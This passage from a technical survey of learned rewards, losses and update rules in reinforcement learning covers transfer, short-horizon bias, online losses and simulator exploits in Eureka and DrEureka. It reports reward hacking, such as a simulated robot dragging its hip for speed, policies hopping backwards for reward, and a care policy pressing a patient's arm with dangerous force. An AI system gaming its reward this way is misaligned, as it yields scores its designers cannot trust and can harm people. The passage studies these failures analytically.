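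Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents in three ways. Some had reversed controls, so the action for left moved them right and the action for up moved them down. Others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. A third group used Q-learning, although the search had used only actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with a value estimate. The same learned reward helped all three groups learn.

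The paper's distinction between "what" and "how" explains this. The learned reward depended on changes in the agent's position, not on which action caused them. With reversed controls, reaching A still earns the same reward, and the agent can learn a new way to get there.

For comparison, the researchers tested two methods that transfer a policy. RL² trains a recurrent policy over entire lifetimes, and MAML finds initial parameters that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Both did badly when the controls were reversed because their policies relied on the old ones. Neither could be applied directly to agents with more actions or a different algorithm. But RL² did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, since its agents already knew how to move around the room, while agents under the learned reward started by acting randomly.

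These results are good evidence that fitting to one learner can be avoided, but they cover only one small task. The paper describes the reversed controls as a change in the environment's dynamics, but it uses the term narrowly, because the room, the objects and the goal stayed the same.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that a reward can also encode a good deal about "how" an agent should behave. In a version of the task where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalize the agent's current behaviour a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster afterwards. The penalty helps an agent that changes its behaviour slowly, but an agent that could switch at once would only lose by giving up the better object early. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether this reward transferred to other algorithms.

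The findings of Zheng and of Booth are compatible. Zheng and colleagues tested whether one learned reward was useful to a new kind of agent, while Booth and colleagues tested whether thousands of rewards kept their order. A reward can help a new learner a great deal and still be far from the best one for it. For example, under the most robust reward in Booth's retests, agents with the higher learning rate still ate, but much less than they could have.

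### Learned losses on other networks

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, found that one learned loss worked with networks of different depths. Such transfer might seem less likely for a loss than for a reward, because a loss is more closely involved in the learner's updates. The paper's method, ML³, represents the loss as a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units.

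The loss can be used with other networks because it depends on the learner's outputs and not directly on its parameters. If $f_\phi(x)$ is the output of a learner with parameters $\phi$, and $y$ is the target or goal, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi L(y, f_\phi(x)) = \nabla_f L(y, f_\phi(x)) \; \nabla_\phi f_\phi(x)$$

The first factor comes from the loss and describes how the output should change. The second comes from the learner's network and describes how its parameters affect that output. A deeper network changes the second factor, but the first can still come from the same loss.

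Bechtle and colleagues trained losses with two-layer policies, then used them to train policies with four architectures of varying depth. The tasks were reaching a target with a simulated two-joint arm and running to a goal with a four-legged robot. Over ten versions of each task, the losses worked for all four architectures. Performance differed between architectures, but only mildly compared with the usual variation in training. With the learned losses, their method, ML³, also needed on average a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance.

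The networks differed in depth, but their outputs had the same meaning and the learners all followed the same update procedure. Zheng and colleagues point out that an ML³ loss, unlike their reward, cannot be transferred to an agent with a different set of actions. The loss takes the action and its probability as inputs, so it depends on what the actions mean.

A loss that depends only on outputs can also be fitted to a single setting of the learner. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model propose losses for training other language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their best-known result is DiscoPOP, which has no connection with DiscoRL. For each pair, let $\rho$ measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.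 With $z = \beta\rho$, the loss is

$$L(z) = \left(1 - \sigma(z/\tau)\right)\ln\left(1 + e^{-z}\right) + \sigma(z/\tau)\, e^{-z}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The formula moves gradually from a standard logistic loss to an exponential one as $z$ increases. The setting $\beta$ determines how strongly the loss responds to $\rho$, and it was 0.05 throughout the search.

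Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP had trouble converging in a later test when $\beta$ was at most 0.01 or at least 2.5. They think this is probably because the search used only $\beta = 0.05$.

The formula supports this explanation, at least for small values of $\beta$. A sensible loss should fall as $\rho$ rises, so that training favours the preferred answer. DiscoPOP's loss rises instead when $z$ is between about −0.12 and 0.07. At $\beta = 0.05$, this corresponds to values of $\rho$ between −2.4 and 1.4. Every pair starts inside this range, at $\rho = 0$, where the loss pushes $\rho$ down. Training still succeeds, presumably because updates for other pairs move it out of the range. At $\beta = 0.01$, the range extends from −11.9 to 7.2, which makes it much harder to leave.

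At $\beta = 2.5$ the range almost disappears, so it cannot explain the problem at that setting. But the loss is 50 times as steep at the start as it was during the search, so a step size that suited the original setting may be far too large.

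## Learners trained for longer than in the search

A reward or loss can suit its learner and still fail if training lasts longer than it did in the search. Searches use short training because the outer loop has to repeat it for every candidate. *Online Loss Function Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that evolutionary searches for loss functions typically try 25 to 100 candidates in each of 25 to 100 rounds. That requires 625 to 10,000 training runs, so these searches often stop each run after 1,000 updates or fewer. Gaspard chose lifetimes of 100,000 to one million steps for GREMLIN mainly to save computation, although the test runs lasted four million steps.

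Researchers use the word "horizon" for three lengths: how far ahead the discount factor makes the agent look, how long an episode lasts, and how long the agent's lifetime is, which may contain thousands of episodes. The Hungry-Thirsty results on discount factors concern how far ahead the agent looks within an episode. A longer lifetime can change which reward or loss is best even when the discount factor and the episodes stay the same.

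### Where the meta-gradient stops

Searches that use meta-gradients look ahead even less. Suppose again that a learner with parameters $\phi_j$ takes steps of size $\alpha$ down the gradient of a learned loss $L_\theta$, and that $F$ is the outer score. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final score after $N$ updates is

$$\frac{dF(\phi_N)}{d\theta} = -\alpha \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \nabla F(\phi_N)^\top \left[(I-\alpha H_{N-1})\cdots(I-\alpha H_{j+1})\right] B_j$$

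Here $B_j$ describes how a change in $\theta$ alters the gradient used in update $j$, $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature) of the loss at update $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product in brackets carries the effect of update $j$ through the later updates to the end of training.

To compute this, the program has to store the learner's parameters at every update. For a network with one million four-byte parameters, 100,000 updates need 400 gigabytes. Where the curvature is negative, a factor in the product exceeds 1, and 10,000 factors of 1.01 multiply to about $10^{43}$.

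Most methods therefore take a learner at some update $m$, run only $K$ more updates, and use

$$-\alpha \sum_{j=m}^{m+K-1} \nabla F(\phi_{m+K})^\top \left[(I-\alpha H_{m+K-1})\cdots(I-\alpha H_{j+1})\right] B_j$$

The truncated gradient differs from the full derivative in two ways. It uses the score at update $m+K$, so later effects don't count. Its sum also starts at $m$, which holds $\phi_m$ fixed even though the learned loss helped to produce it. If an update lowers the score at first but eventually leads to a better learner, the truncated gradient includes only the drop. In reinforcement learning this discourages exploration, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the return at first.

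How much the truncation leaves out depends on the curvature. For a single parameter with curvature $h$ and step size $\alpha$, each factor is $1-\alpha h$. With a step size of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, each later step halves the effect of an update. If $B_j$ is the same throughout, the last five updates account for 97% of the loss's influence on the final parameter. With the same step size and a curvature of 0.01, each later step preserves 99.5% of the effect, and the last five updates in a run of 1,000 account for only 2.5% of the influence.

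### A quadratic with two curvatures

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) worked out the consequences of training for longer than in the search, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The outer search chooses only the step size and, in the full version, the momentum. This is relevant to learned losses because scaling a loss scales the step in plain gradient descent.

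The learner has parameters $x_i$ with curvatures $h_i$, and the best value of each is zero. At every update the learner sees a noisy version of the problem in which the minimum has moved to a random point $c_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If $A_i$ is the expected value of $x_i^2$, the expected loss and the effect of one update without momentum are

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\left(A_i + \sigma_i^2\right), \qquad A_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

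The first part of the update moves the parameter towards zero, and the second adds noise. The step size that gives the lowest expected loss one update later is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 \left(A_i + \sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Suppose there are two parameters, a steep one with curvature 1 and a shallow one with curvature 0.01. As in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the noise variance is $1/h_i$, where $h_i$ is the curvature, so it is 1 for the steep parameter and 100 for the shallow one. The steep parameter starts at 10 and the shallow one at 100, so each adds 50 to the excess loss, which is the loss beyond what the noise makes unavoidable.

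The formula gives a first step size of $101/101.01$, or almost exactly 1. One update brings the steep parameter as close to zero as the noise allows at that step size. After that, the quickest way to lower the loss is to shrink the step size, because this reduces the noise in the steep parameter. But the shallow parameter moves only 1% of the way to zero per update at a step size of 1, and less at smaller step sizes.

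The table compares a search that repeats this one-step choice at every update with a schedule meant for 1,000 updates. The schedule keeps the step size at 1 for the first 900 updates, then lowers it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/101.

| Updates | Step size, one-step search | Excess loss, one-step search | Step size, long schedule | Excess loss, long schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 49.5 | 1.00 | 49.5 |
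| 100 | 0.4 | 14 | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

After 1,000 updates, the one-step search has left the shallow parameter about 16 away from its best value, and this error accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. Under the long schedule, the steep parameter stays noisy for 900 updates, and the last 100 remove most of the noise. Even a constant step size of 0.39, the best constant for a run of this length, would reduce the excess loss to 0.14. The one-step search always chooses the best step size for the next update, but it takes only that update into account, while the benefit of a large step along the shallow direction is spread over hundreds of updates.

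Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a quadratic with 1,000 parameters. After 250 updates, the loss was 4.25 with a schedule optimized for the final loss, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 63.86 with the one-step schedule. The bias occurs only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. When they removed the noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that the one-step choice is optimal for gradient descent without momentum if there is only one parameter, or if every parameter has the same curvature and noise. Larger training batches, or methods that even out the curvature, might therefore reduce the bias, but Wu and colleagues left open whether existing methods do this well enough.

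### The same bias in neural networks

In their first neural network experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They searched for an initial learning rate (the step size) and a rate of decay, and scored each choice by the training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates. The exponent that controls the decay differed by a factor of more than 100 between the shortest and longest searches. The schedule chosen for 100 updates gave better results at first, but by 20,000 updates its training loss was more than 1,000 times that of the schedule chosen for 20,000. Differences in classification error were smaller, but the schedule chosen for 1,000 updates had a noticeably higher test error than those chosen for 5,000 and 20,000.

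A search might avoid this by adjusting the learning rate during training instead of fixing a schedule in advance. Wu and colleagues tested such a search, with a five-update lookahead, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The search quickly cut the learning rate to almost nothing from widely different starting values, and training became very slow. To remove noise from the lookahead, they also tried using the same batch of examples for all five updates, but the learning rate then became so large that training was unstable.

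These searches optimized their short-term objective thoroughly, with 100 outer updates for every ten updates of the network. In some earlier trials, the outer optimization was poor, and the settings got stuck at values that happened to work well. A search that seems to work may therefore depend on a weak outer optimizer, and a better one could make the trained network worse. This is causal Goodhart, with performance after a few updates as the proxy.

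### Losses that change during training

A learned loss can favour early training through its shape as well as its scale. Raymond and colleagues studied this with ML³, the neural-network loss of Bechtle and colleagues, which they trained by scoring a newly initialised model after one update. This method is offline, meaning that the loss stays fixed once the search ends. A loss learned from new models may not suit a model that already classifies most examples correctly.

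Their alternative, AdaLFL, starts from an offline loss and continues to change it while the model trains. After each model update, the program measures the ordinary task loss, usually on held-out examples, and adjusts the learned loss so that the same update would have worked better:

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{task}}\!\left(\phi_{j+1}(\theta_j)\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the task loss and $\eta$ is the step size of the outer loop. The learned loss now has to suit only the current stage of training.

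The table gives test error rates from Raymond and colleagues, each averaged over ten runs. The baseline is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The last column comes from a control that kept cross-entropy and adjusted only the learning rate online.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Offline loss | Online loss | Online learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.25% | 0.94% | 0.91% | 0.97% |
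| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.4% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.3% | 10.2% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.7% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN 28-10 | 30.5% | 31.1% | 26.7% | 22.9% |
| SVHN, WRN 16-8 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The online loss beat the offline one on every task. On MNIST the difference was tiny, which Raymond and colleagues attribute to training being much the same at the start and the end. On the harder image tasks, the offline loss did about as well as cross-entropy. It failed most clearly at predicting Californian house prices, where its mean squared error was 0.0276, against 0.0157 for the ordinary loss.

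Scoring the offline loss after more updates barely helped. On CIFAR-10 with AllCNN-C, test error fell from 10.2% with one update to 9.7% with 20, about as many as fit in the memory of a consumer graphics card. Small extensions are therefore not enough, but 20 updates are still a very small part of training, so this result leaves open how well a much longer window would work.

Part of the online method's advantage comes from the learning rate. Cross-entropy had a fixed learning rate in these comparisons, but a loss that changes scale during training also changes the effective step size. The online learning rate alone did better than the online loss on three of the twelve tasks, including those with the two largest networks. It did worse on the other nine, so the shape of the loss probably matters too. A fairer baseline would have used cross-entropy with a well-tuned schedule.

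AdaLFL also looks only one update ahead, so it does not remove the short-horizon bias. Its losses often flattened once the model had nearly converged, which in effect stopped training. Raymond and colleagues note that this can prevent overfitting but can also end training too soon, much as the learning rates did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The problem may have been less severe in AdaLFL because its outer loop took only one very small step per model update.

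The online method takes longer. Training ResNet-18 took 8.4 hours with it, compared with 2.2 hours for the offline method, including its search, and 1.8 hours for plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the online method took 50 hours and cross-entropy took 9. The online method also produces no reusable loss, so every new model needs its own search and the loss never has to transfer to a longer run.

### Rules that know how much time is left

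A learned rule can stay fixed and still behave differently early and late in training if it receives the time as an input. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave Learned Policy Gradient two extra inputs, $n/N$, which is the number of steps so far divided by the planned total, and $\log N$. The rule can then explore for longer when more steps are planned.

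They trained the rule by evolution strategies, a method that estimates a gradient from random changes to the rule's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\left(F_M(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) - F_M(\theta - \sigma\epsilon)\right)\right]$$

The program draws a random direction $\epsilon$ and makes two copies of the rule, one shifted a small distance $\sigma$ in that direction and the other shifted the opposite way. Each copy trains a new agent on the same random task $M$ for a complete lifetime, and $F_M$ is the agent's return at the end. The rule then moves towards the copy that did better. Jackson and colleagues recorded only which copy did better, so that tasks with large rewards did not dominate.

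Evolution needs only the final score, so it avoids truncation and its memory use does not grow with the lifetime. But it gets much less information from each training run. With the settings used for Learned Policy Gradient, a lifetime of one million steps contains about 780 agent updates. Meta-gradients computed every five updates could change the rule 156 times, whereas evolution can update it only at the end. Each pair of full training runs tests only one random direction, so the search has to average over many pairs.

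Jackson and colleagues compared rules with and without the time inputs on grid worlds that the search had not used, over a range of training lengths, some of which were also new. Evolution trained both rules, so the comparison isolates the effect of the inputs. The rule with the inputs had a higher final return at every length. In a task with sparse rewards, it reached the best performance in an eighth of the steps the rule without them needed. In a task with dense rewards, it kept improving after the other rule levelled off.

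At any given step, agents with a long lifetime usually did worse than agents with a short one. The long-lived agents kept their policies random for longer and surpassed the short-lived agents' final scores later. The ordinary rule reduced randomness on the same timetable whatever the lifetime, so it could not suit both short and long training. Adding a hand-designed learning-rate schedule to the ordinary rule made no significant difference.

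Meta-gradients did not produce this behaviour, although the rule had the same inputs. The resulting agents had lower returns at every training length, and their updates followed nearly the same pattern in short and long lifetimes. This is expected with truncation, because a score taken after five updates reflects almost nothing of what early exploration achieves later. Meta-training therefore does not encourage the rule to make good use of its time input.

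A second experiment used Learned Policy Optimization, a more restricted rule related to PPO. The search used a single game, a simplified version of Space Invaders, and gave the rule only $n/N$ as its time input. The resulting rule encouraged randomness at the start of training and discouraged it at the end. It significantly outperformed both PPO and the version without the time input on a wide range of tasks, including simulated robots that the search had not used. The robot runs lasted 50 million steps, compared with 10 million for the simplified Atari games. The comparison used only three random seeds. In many tasks the new rule overtook PPO only towards the end of training, so a search that stopped early would have ranked it below PPO.

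Such a rule depends on an accurate value of $N$. If someone extends a run past its planned end, the rule will already have made the policy less random, and the agent may have trouble learning anything new.

### Learning from a later version of the learner

Bootstrapped meta-gradients keep the short derivative but change what the learner aims for. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, run the learner for $K$ updates as usual, then continue for another $L$ updates to get a target. The outer loop minimizes

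$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{target}} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi_K}\right)$$

which measures how far the policy after $K$ updates is from the later one. The program treats the target as fixed and does not differentiate through the extra updates, so looking further ahead needs little more memory. As *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) explains, this encourages the learner to reach the target policy in fewer updates.

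Flennerhag and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, where it adjusted the settings of an agent's loss during training. The median score rose from about 350% of human level with ordinary meta-gradients to about 610%. Much of this gain came from the new objective being easier to optimize, since the score was already about 520% with a target only one update ahead. The researchers attribute about 30% of the improvement to looking further ahead.

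The method also has a weakness, because the learner generates its own targets. If the learned rule makes all the extra updates, a bad rule can produce a bad target and then learn to reach it faster. This derailed the search in some tests, so Flennerhag and colleagues made the last update towards the target with an ordinary hand-designed loss. Their best Atari result used a target only four updates ahead, so the method reduces the short-horizon bias, but the outer loop still does not account for the learner's whole lifetime.

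### Rewards in longer training

For rewards, longer training brings another danger. A policy may keep improving under the reward until it finds behaviour that the reward wrongly values. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested for this after repairing faulty hand-written rewards. Their method adds a learned correction to the original reward:

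$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, a policy trains under the current reward, and a simulated judge with access to the true reward states whether it prefers that policy's behaviour or a reference policy's. The correction $g$, a neural network, then learns from all the preferences so far. This method learns rewards from preferences rather than by searching over outer scores, but like the search, it uses only the behaviour that policies reach in a training run of limited length.

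One of the tasks was to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The original reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment, so a policy trained on it saved money at the expense of the patient's health. The three horizons are very different in this task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. An episode lasted 5,760 steps, and training in each round lasted about 1.5 million steps, or roughly 260 full episodes.

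Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and used them to train new policies with different random seeds. This is similar to the relearner test of McKinney and colleagues, but the results were better. The new policies performed nearly optimally in glucose monitoring and in simulations of traffic and pandemic restrictions. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks stayed the same or improved. In glucose monitoring, performance declined when training ran substantially longer.

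The discount factor and the episode length had not changed, so the decline came from the longer lifetime. The policy probably discovered behaviour that had never appeared in the comparisons, so the reward had never been corrected for it. The experiment used only three seeds and did not test this explanation, but it does show that a reward can pass a retraining test at the original length and still fail when training runs longer.

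Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This limit would have prevented the decline in glucose monitoring, but it would have lost the gains from longer training in the pandemic task. The number of steps is only a rough guide, because a more efficient learner might find the same harmful behaviour in fewer steps.

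## Exploited simulators and changed environments

A learned reward that suits its tasks, learner and training length can still depend on an error in the simulator. Reward searches for robots usually run in simulation, because running hundreds of trial policies on a real robot would take too long and could break it. But a simulator only approximates friction, contact and motor behaviour, and a policy that exploits an error in the approximation can get a score that no real robot could match.

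### How a physics error gets into a reward

If $M$ is the simulator and $M^*$ the real world, the simulated score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$F_M(\pi) = F_{M^*}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. A search that maximizes $F_M$ favours rewards whose policies have a large positive error. Repeating the training runs removes the luck of a random seed, but it does not remove this error, which is the same every time.

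Suppose a search over reward functions keeps the one that produces the fastest four-legged robot in simulation. The simulator models ground contact badly, so the robot can slide at 3 metres per second with all its feet down, while ordinary walking reaches 2. One candidate reward gives a point per metre per second of forward speed, and its learner finds walking but not the slide. Another candidate adds 2 points for each time step with all four feet on the ground, perhaps to encourage stability, and its learner soon finds the slide. The search keeps the reward with the bonus because its robot moves faster.

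Correcting the contact model then slows sliding to 0.5 metres per second. A new learner trained on the plain speed reward walks, but one trained on the reward with the bonus still slides, because sliding earns 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 per step and walking earns 2. Retraining in the corrected simulator removes an ordinary exploit, but not this one, because the search built a bonus for sliding into the reward.

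A search can also introduce a flaw by leaving something out, such as a penalty on rough movement. If that penalty keeps learners away from an exploit, removing it raises the score.

### Eureka's loop

Eureka is the best-known search in which a language model writes and revises the reward code. The model, originally GPT-4, receives a description of the task and the parts of the environment's code that define its states and actions. It writes 16 reward functions in each round. It then writes the next 16 using the function with the best task score and a record of how that function's components changed during training. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, or up to 400 training runs per task.

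When the model saw only the task score, without the record of the reward components, results on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average. With the full record, Eureka's rewards beat rewards from human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies under each reward, so a lucky run during the search could not decide the result. But they used the same simulator as in the search, so a policy that exploited a physics error would have kept its advantage.

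The Eureka paper also acknowledges that the task score may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait, though it was a little slower, to the one produced by Eureka's highest-scoring reward.

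### From simulation to a real robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, tried such rewards on a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The task was to run forward at 2 metres per second. Without any instruction about safety, the search produced

$$r = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|a_t - a_{t-1}| - 0.25\,\|\omega\|$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $a_t$ is the command to the joints and $\omega$ is the body's rate of rotation. In simulation, the policy ran at 1.83 metres per second by dragging three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

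Ma and colleagues then added a safety instruction to the prompt. It told the language model that the policy would run on a real robot, and asked for smooth leg movements and a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground. The new reward was a product:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|z-0.34|}\; e^{-5d}\; e^{-0.1\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|}\; \mathbf{1}\{\text{joints within limits}\}$$

Here $z$ is the height of the torso and $d$ measures its tilt. Because the terms multiply, speed cannot fully make up for bad posture. A torso that sinks to 0.20 metres halves the whole reward, whereas the earlier reward had no term for height.

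| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.83 | 0 |
| Yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The outer score was the sum of $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the steps of an episode. At steady speeds of 1.83 and 1.70, the score is 0.89 and 0.70 per step, so a search choosing between these two rewards would have kept the first, which failed on the robot. The safety instruction changes only which rewards the language model proposes, not how they are scored. If a proposal omitted the safety terms and led to a faster gait, the search would still choose it. The comparison covers only one final reward from each version, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

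In another task, where a robot hand had to turn a cube, Ma and colleagues did limit the score itself. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds, so they counted at most 0.25 radians per second. Without the cap, one false reading of 25 radians per second would have counted as much as 100 steps at the intended speed.

Ma and colleagues also used domain randomization, which trains a policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses and motor strengths, so that the policy cannot rely on one set of values. DrEureka first varies one physical parameter at a time to find the range in which the policy trained under the new reward still succeeds. For gravity, the test covered changes of up to 10 metres per second squared in each direction and kept changes of up to 1. The language model then picks narrower ranges within these limits. In one case it limited the change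 in gravity to 0.2, to represent slight slopes. The model wrote 16 sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues tested policies from all 16 on the robot.

| Source of the ranges | Average speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No randomization | 1.21 |
| Language model, without the tested limits | 0.09 |
| Random choice within the tested limits | 0.98 |
| Existing human-designed ranges | 1.35 |
| The full tested limits | 1.43 |
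| Language model, within the tested limits | 1.66 |

All six rows use the reward from the search with the safety instruction. A complete human-designed system, with its own reward and ranges, averaged 1.32. The best of the 16 sets reached 1.83, but Ma and colleagues chose it by its results on the robot, so the average of the sets, 1.66, is a fairer figure. Without the tested limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that the researchers counted their speed as zero.

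Randomization has two limits as a remedy for a flawed reward. DrEureka chooses the reward at the simulator's default settings and randomizes only afterwards, so randomization makes the policy more robust but doesn't change the reward. Randomization also covers only errors that the randomized parameters can represent. If every version of the simulator uses the same faulty contact code, a slide like the one in the example may work in all of them.

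Randomizing a simulator's parameters sometimes helps with errors that those parameters do not represent. Ma and colleagues used DrEureka to train the robot to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator treated as rigid. Their prompt described the real ball as soft and bouncy, and the language model set wide ranges for friction and bounce. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the real ball for 15 seconds on average, compared with 11 in the simulator, where random disturbances made the task harder. Outdoors, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

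### Fourteen methods in one program

Eureka has had many successors, each with its own tasks, language model and training procedure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 methods into a common program, BIRD, that divides the loop into five stages: writing rewards, checking the code, training policies, evaluating them and choosing which rewards to revise. Some methods also check that a reward ranks known successes above known failures, to avoid training policies with an obviously bad one.

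The study compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks from four benchmarks and used one language model, Claude Opus 5, to write every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, or four for CARD.

| Method | How it develops rewards | How it ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward from the latest round | Task score |
| R* | Also swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers | Task score |
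| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier rewards | Task score |
| REvolve | Evolves several separate populations | Task score (human preferences in the original) |
| CARD | Revises a single reward in each round | No ranking |
| RDA | Divides the task into parts and revises the best reward | A model that watches the policy's behaviour |

REvolve did best on three of the four benchmarks and came behind RDA on HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently and clearly better than another, even though some are much more complicated than Eureka.

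The study then tested 30 individual design choices by adding each to Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success as the outer score
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the search.

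With 30 tests and 95% confidence intervals, choices that had no effect would produce about 0.75 apparent improvements on average. Four improvements is well above that, but one of the four could be due to chance.

Many of the design choices that failed to help came from published methods, and papers usually test them within one method on a few tasks. People who design reward searches can therefore overfit too, by keeping whatever improved their own method on their own benchmark.

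The study also developed its own method and checked it for this problem. It started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, raised the success rate on those tasks by 0.21. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from the best of 24 attempts and ERA-U trained 40 policies per search, while most of the others trained 24 to 30. But ERA-U still ranked above RDA when every task used in development was excluded. ERA-S, a variant that ranked rewards by the reference reward, came first overall.

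### High scores for the wrong behaviour

All these comparisons use benchmark scores. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies for whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved naturally.

The clips included the nine HumanoidBench policies that the raters judged unnatural even though they earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The reference reward for walking rewards an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these requires the robot to take steps or face the way it is going, so the scripted policies could earn about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

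The raters knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. On clips that both rated, they agreed well on completion (rank correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Because nearly every policy looked unnatural, the ratings cannot show whether a higher score makes behaviour worse, so the scripted policies are stronger evidence against the reference reward.

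In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, one policy scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect the patient's preferences.

These are failures of the outer score, which differ from overfitting to a sound score. Speed was a sensible measure for the four-legged robot, but the simulated speed was wrong, as testing on the real machine immediately showed. A perfect simulator would not fix HumanoidBench, because a real robot could still earn the reward by hopping backwards at the right speed. The two problems can occur together. The simulated Go1 visibly dragged its hip, which the speed score ignored, and the real robot then fell, which showed that the gait did not transfer.

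If a judge that watches videos replaces the score, it can miss important quantities that are hard to see. The raters' judgments of completion followed the benchmark score closely on Meta-World (0.78) but only loosely on Assistax (0.36), where success depends partly on contact force. The study suggests giving such judges force and speed measurements as well as images.

### Learning beside another learner

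An environment can also change because something in it is learning. A partner that learns, for example, keeps changing what the agent's actions lead to. Zheng and colleagues reversed an agent's controls and found that learned rewards still worked, but nothing in that environment reacted to the agent.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103, the update rule that Google DeepMind discovered by training single agents on 103 games. They used the rule unchanged to train agents alongside partners that were also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for cooperating agents.

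A rising team score does not show which agent has improved. Let $F_0$ and $P_0$ be the agent and its partner before training, and $F_T$ and $P_T$ the same two afterwards. If $J_{10}$ is the return when the trained agent plays with the untrained partner, and the other subscripts work the same way, then

$$J_{11} - J_{00} = \underbrace{(J_{10} - J_{00})}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{(J_{01} - J_{00})}_{\text{partner}} + \underbrace{(J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00})}_{\text{the two together}}$$

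In a navigation task, agents had to reach their assigned places at the same time. After a short training run, the Disco103 team's return had risen by 1.07. The agent's own contribution to this change was −0.12, so the gain came from the partner and from how the two had adapted to each other.

A trained agent may do badly with an untrained partner because it has learned to expect a competent one, so Luo and Li also tested each agent with ten unfamiliar partners. With these partners, the agent's return changed by −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02). In the short runs, then, the agent gained little or nothing it could use with other partners, but the evidence that it got worse is weaker.

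In a separate comparison, MAPPO was far ahead of Disco103 after 131,080 steps. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on return but not on finishing the task.

| Navigation after 1,048,640 steps | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Return with its own partner | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Gain in return with unfamiliar partners | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Task completed with its own partner | 67.7% | 94.5% |
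| Task completed with unfamiliar partners | 46.1% | 95.0% |

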